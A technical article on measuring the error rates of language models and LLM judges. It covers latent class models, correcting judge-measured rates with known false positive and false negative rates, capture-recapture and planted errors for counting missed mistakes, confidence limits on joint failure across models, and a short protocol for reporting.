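The actual odds were 290 to 29, or ten to one. Three independent judges would have given almost the same odds, since 2.125³ is 9.6. In the two-label calculation, nine independent judges would all agree on only about 31 items in 1,000. The real judges all agreed on roughly ten times as many.

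The 90.9% figure has a 95% interval of about 87% to 94%, and it doesn't apply to other tasks. At least 14 of the 29 unanimous errors come from the one-third of items that people disagreed on most.

The probability that an answer is correct depends on how likely it was beforehand, as well as on how many models agree on it. In *Small hallucinations, big problems*, Kucharski imagines using language models to scan the daily news for an event that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening on any given day. If a model is wrong 1% of the time, then over 1,000 days it will report about one real event and ten false ones, so only 9% of its reports will be right. If a second, independent model also reports the event, the probability that the event is real rises to 91%. But if the second model repeats half of the first one's false reports, the probability rises only to 16%.

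Measuring accuracy under agreement is safer than calculating it. A person labels a random sample of the answers on which all the models agreed, and the developer estimates the residual error by multiplying the error rate in that sample by the share of answers the system accepts. Suppose a system accepts unanimous answers, which cover 80% of questions, and sends the rest to an expert who always answers correctly. If six of 300 sampled answers are wrong, the estimated error rate among accepted answers is 2%, with a 95% interval of 0.7% to 4.3%. The residual error is 1.6% of all questions, with an interval of 0.6% to 3.4%.

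### Estimating error rates without labels

Because labels are expensive, statisticians have developed latent class models, which estimate error rates from the pattern of agreement alone. Zhang and Martinez tested two of these models on their repeated judgments without using the human labels.

Let q be the share of candidate answers that are right, f the chance that the judge accepts a wrong one, and h the chance that it rejects a right one. If the judge's n verdicts on an item are independent once we know whether the candidate answer is right, the number of acceptances, k, follows a mixture of two binomial distributions:

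P(k) = (1 − q) × Binomial(k; n, f) + q × Binomial(k; n, 1 − h)

A program then finds the values of q, f and h that best fit the counts. If a judge accepts an item nine times out of ten, the item is probably right and the one rejection is probably a mistake. The program therefore estimates the error rates from disagreements between verdicts on the same item.

The binomial model estimates a judge's error from disagreement among its repeated verdicts, so it can't detect mistakes the judge makes every time. Suppose 500 of 1,000 candidate answers are right, and the judge makes a mistake on 20% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones, always giving the same verdict on an item. In all ten runs, it accepts the same 400 right answers and 100 wrong ones and rejects the other 500. The binomial model fits these counts perfectly with f and h at zero, so it would estimate that the judge makes no errors,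 even though it is wrong on 20% of the items.

Zhang and Martinez found that the binomial model underestimated the total error rate (f + h) in all 42 combinations of judge, prompt and benchmark, with a median shortfall of 0.31. None of its 95% intervals for f contained the value calculated from human labels.

Their correction replaces each binomial distribution with a beta-binomial one, which adds ρ as a parameter. On the balanced benchmark, the new intervals for f contained the true value in 19 of 21 settings, but their average width was 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 12 times that of the binomial model's intervals. The new intervals represent the uncertainty much better, but they are often too wide to be useful in practice.

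Estimating ρ also takes more verdicts. Three per item are enough if ρ is known. Four are not always enough if it isn't, even with an unlimited number of items. Zhang and Martinez give an example in which two quite different judges produce exactly the same distribution of counts:

| | First possibility | Second possibility |
|---|---|---|
| Share of candidate answers that are right (q) | 50% | 25% |
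| False acceptance rate (f) | 15% | 38% |
| False rejection rate (h) | 10% | 5% |
| ρ | 0.50 | 0.71 |

A fifth verdict per item distinguishes the two. Zhang and Martinez prove that five verdicts are enough for nearly all parameter values if ρ is below 1.

In practice, a ρ close to 1 causes nearly as much trouble. In their simulations, collecting 20 verdicts instead of 10 made little difference.

The model also cannot work without labels if the judge accepts wrong answers more often than right ones. A judge that accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones produces the same counts as a judge that does the reverse, if we also swap the shares of right and wrong answers. Without labels, the model therefore has to assume that the judge accepts right answers more often. This assumption failed in seven of the 42 settings, all on the harder benchmark with the reference answer withheld, and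 in those settings the model tended to rank wrong answers above right ones.

Even when the assumption holds, a latent class model works well only if the gap between the two acceptance rates is fairly large. With a gap above 0.8, the model ranked a random right answer above a random wrong one 96% of the time, compared with 70% for gaps between 0.2 and 0.5. Zhang and Martinez advise measuring the gap on a small labelled sample before relying on the model.

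A few labels can greatly improve the estimate of q. Labelling 10% of the items reduced its average error from 12 percentage points to 3 where judges accepted right answers more often than wrong ones, and from 27 to 4 where they didn't. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit because the researchers chose labelled items with representative proportions of right and wrong answers. The labels did not help the model identify which of the other items were right.

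If a developer only needs an overall rate, there are simpler methods. Prediction-powered inference takes the judge's average verdict over all items and adds the average difference between human and machine verdicts on a random labelled sample. It doesn't depend on a model of how the judge makes mistakes. Indeed's *Calibrating LLM-Based Population Estimates with Human Validation* instead corrects the measured rate using the judge's known error rates, which amounts to

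true rate = (measured rate − false positive rate) / (1 − false positive rate − false negative rate)

Suppose a judge flags 6% of a chatbot's answers as hallucinations. If it wrongly flags 1% of good answers and misses half of the hallucinations, the true hallucination rate is (0.06 − 0.01)/(0.50 − 0.01), or 10.2%. A developer who took the judge's error rates from the binomial model could easily conclude that 6% was about right.

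### Counting errors that nobody found

Capture-recapture is another way to estimate missed errors from agreement. Biologists use it to estimate the size of an animal population from how many marked animals they catch a second time. *Cardinalities in proofreading* describes the version that the mathematician George Pólya suggested for two proofreaders. If *Cardinalities in proofreading* (2025) is right to treat their work as independent, and they find a and b errors with c in common, the total number of errors is about

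ab/c

The first proofreader found a share c/b of the errors that the second one found. If the two work independently, the first should have found the same share of all the errors. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) applies the same idea to pairs of quality inspectors.

Suppose a text has 100 errors, and two language models checking it each find 60, with 50 in common. The formula estimates 60 × 60/50, or 72 errors. Together the checkers have found 70, so only two errors seem to remain, but 30 actually do. If the checkers had worked independently, they would have had only 36 in common and missed 16, and the formula would have given the right total. A large overlap can mean that the checkers are thorough or that they find the same easy errors, but the formula always treats it as a sign of thoroughness.

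More data of the same kind won't solve the problem. Let R be the factor by which the odds that one checker finds an error are higher if the other has found it. With 50 errors found by both checkers and ten found by each one alone, the number missed is

R × (10 × 10)/50 = 2R

If R is 1, the checkers are independent and have missed two errors, but if R is 15, they have missed 30. The counts fit both values equally well. In *Sensitivity and Uncertainty Analysis for Two-Stream Capture-Recapture in Epidemiological Surveillance*, Jiandong Chen therefore sets such unknown quantities to a range of plausible values and reports how the estimate changes. If the checkers instead specialise in different errors, their small overlap makes the estimate too high.

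Capture-recapture seems to be rare in work on language models' errors. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) uses it to test an AI agent, which has to estimate how many distinct documents several sources contain. In one run the agent named the method but did a different calculation.

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) has the kind of data the method needs. It compared the paragraphs that Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and a group of smaller models flagged when reviewing scientific papers. All three flagged about 32% of the paragraphs that at least one of them flagged. This overlap can't show how many problems all three missed. Human reviewers mostly flagged different paragraphs from the AI reviewers, so a second list from a person may miss different errors than a list from a model.

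The way a study counts errors can hide the same problem. *LLM Code Reviews* reports that GPT-5.5 found 59.5% of the confirmed defects in the code it reviewed. That percentage excludes defects that nobody found and confirmed. In the example above, each checker would appear to find 60 of 70 known errors, or 86%, when it found 60% of all errors.

Planting errors in a text gives an estimate that doesn't assume the checkers are independent. If two checkers together find 70% of the planted errors and 70 real ones, the estimated total is 100 real errors, so about 30 remain. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) inserted 177 errors into astrophysics papers and 180 into machine learning papers. The best systems found 71% of the astrophysics errors and 81% of the machine learning errors. Two smaller reviewers tuned for machine learning found less than 3% of either set.

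This estimate depends on how closely the planted errors resemble real ones. For example, *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) changed a paper's claimed speed-up from 2.25 to 2.5 times, which contradicted results elsewhere in that paper. A real misconception might appear consistently throughout a text and be much harder to catch. If several systems or prompts are tested on the same planted errors, the analysis also needs standard errors clustered by planted error. That study grouped its results this way, into 145 groups.

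### Limits on joint failure and on the gain from combining models

The all-wrong rate, β, limits what voting or routing can achieve, so a developer needs to know how precisely a sample estimates it. Josef Chen uses the Clopper-Pearson interval, which is based on exact binomial probabilities instead of a normal approximation. If all the models fail on K of n questions, the lower limit of the 95% interval is the value of β at which 2.5% of samples of n questions would contain K or more such failures. The upper limit is the value at which 2.5% of samples would contain K or fewer.

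On MATH-500, the 17 joint failures in 330 problems give limits of 3.0% and 8.1%. Since the best model scored 83.6%, the lower limit caps the gain from choosing among the models' answers at

(100% − 3.0%) − 83.6% = 13.4 points

There were no joint failures on the multiple-choice GPQA-Diamond questions, so the lower limit on β is zero and the gain can be at most 15.4 points, the best model's error rate. The upper limit on β is about 3%, so a perfect selector could score at least about 97%.

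These caps treat the best model's accuracy as exact, although it comes from the same small sample. Chen suggests using a confidence limit for it too. It is simpler to count the questions that the best model got wrong and at least one other model got right. Their share of all the questions is exactly what a perfect selector would gain. There were 37 on MATH-500, or 11.2%, with an interval of about 8% to 15%. The developer should choose the best model on separate questions, because a model that was lucky on this sample would make the possible gain look too small.

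Chandrahas notes that Clopper-Pearson intervals assume independent items. Each question should therefore count once, however many answers each model gave, and questions from the same source need a method that allows for clustering.

### A short protocol

1. Draw questions at random from those the system will face, and record which ones share a document or other source. Set some aside for choosing models, prompts and voting rules, and don't use them to estimate the final error rate.

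2. Run a pilot with about 100 questions and five answers to each, at the temperature users will get. Estimate ρ and use it with the costs to decide how many answers per question to collect. Try a second wording as well. If human graders often disagree with one another, spend more on grading, because extra questions won't fix that, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, points out.

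3. Have people label a random sample of the system's final answers, and a separate random sample of those that passed every automatic check. Nobody will normally look at the second group again, so this may be the only chance to find its errors. Check the answer key for every question that all the models failed.

4. If a language model does the grading, measure its false positive and false negative rates on human-labelled answers of the same kind, and correct the results.

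5. Report the numbers of questions, sources and answers per question, the temperature, and ρ. Give the error rate for a single answer and for the system's final answer, each with a clustered standard error. If there were no errors, give the upper limit based on the number of independent questions or sources.

6. For a system with several models, report how often unanimous answers were right, how many questions every model failed, and how many models were in the pool. Give an interval for each rate.
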